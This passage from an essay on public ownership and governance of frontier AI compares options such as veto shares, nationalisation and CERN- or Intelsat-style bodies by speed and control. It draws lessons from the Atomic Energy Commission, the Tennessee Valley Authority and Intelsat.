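| Chinese-style steering | Mostly private investors | Company or state | Investors | Under way in China |
| Passive public stake | Mostly private investors | Company | Investors and citizens | Months |
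| Veto share | Private investors | Company or state | Investors | Months |
| State-led project | State, perhaps with contractors | State | State and contractors | One to two years |
| Nationalisation now | State | State | Taxpayers, after compensation | Years, with lawsuits |
| Nationalisation after a collapse | State and local utilities | State | Users | Only after a collapse |
| Public option | Public bodies, for their own models | Public bodies, for their own models | Users | Under way on a small scale |
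| Allied partnership | Governments and companies | Washington, after consulting allies | Partners | Several years |
| CERN-style body | Member states | Members, with equal votes | Members and users of its research | Five years or more |
| Intelsat-style body | Investing states | Members, with weighted votes | Members | Several years |
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide | Company or host government | Investors worldwide, and governments through tax | Partly in place |

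Many of the proposals that could start soonest would do the least to change who makes the decisions. A veto share is the main exception, since a government could negotiate one within months and use it to stop a release. If transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, countries will not have time to set up an international institution like CERN, and a veto share combined with well-staffed government testing looks like the best option on this list. If it arrives in the 2040s, slower proposals that give more people a say become realistic, and there is less reason to accept a secret bargain between a president and a few companies.

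### What earlier public projects achieved

The closest American precedent for a state-led project is the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project in 1947. The government owned the country's bomb-grade material and let contractors run many of its plants, as it had during the war. The commission helped build an arsenal of about 31,000 warheads by 1967 and developed reactors that private companies later used to generate electricity.

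Public ownership did not stop the commission from endangering people. It exposed people living downwind of its Nevada test site to radioactive fallout while assuring them they were safe. At Hanford, in Washington state, its plants left leaking tanks of waste that the government is still cleaning up. Public ownership is supposed to prevent such harmful shortcuts, but military urgency and secrecy gave public managers their own reasons to take them. The commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating it. Largely because of that conflict, Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to a separate agency.

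The comparison with AI fails in two ways. The government had its nuclear monopoly from the beginning, so it had no shareholders to buy out. A thief can also copy a model's weights onto a few disks, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Chips are more comparable to nuclear materials. Belfield notes that only one to three companies in the world can do many of the steps in making AI hardware, while each type of equipment covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A state could therefore imitate the commission's control over materials more easily than its control over knowledge.

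The Tennessee Valley Authority is a more encouraging example for supporters of a public option. During the First World War the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make explosives. Kim writes that Henry Ford tried to take them over in 1921, promising cheap fertiliser and a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and in 1933 it created the authority, which built more dams, controlled floods and brought cheap electricity to a poor region. President Roosevelt wanted public power to be a yardstick for what private utilities charged.

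The authority's reservoirs also displaced thousands of families, and in 2008 one of its power plants spilled more than a billion gallons of coal ash and water. The authority is a better precedent for public data centres than for public models. Customers can't tell one company's electricity from another's, and a dam can produce it for a century, but a public AI model would be out of date within a year or two, so the government would have to keep paying to replace it.

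Intelsat is the best evidence that countries will join a project that one of them dominates. Eleven countries signed the first agreements in 1964. The United States held over 60% of the votes at first, but later rules capped any member's share at 40%. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and by July 1969 its network covered the world, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. More than a hundred countries eventually joined, and the members privatised the organisation in 2001.

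Those countries joined because American technology offered them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Today they can buy access to frontier models from several competing companies, so an AI version of Intelsat would have to offer them more than access. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a separate network, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two networks could coexist without endangering anyone, but if China stayed out of a shared AI project, the race to build superintelligence would continue.
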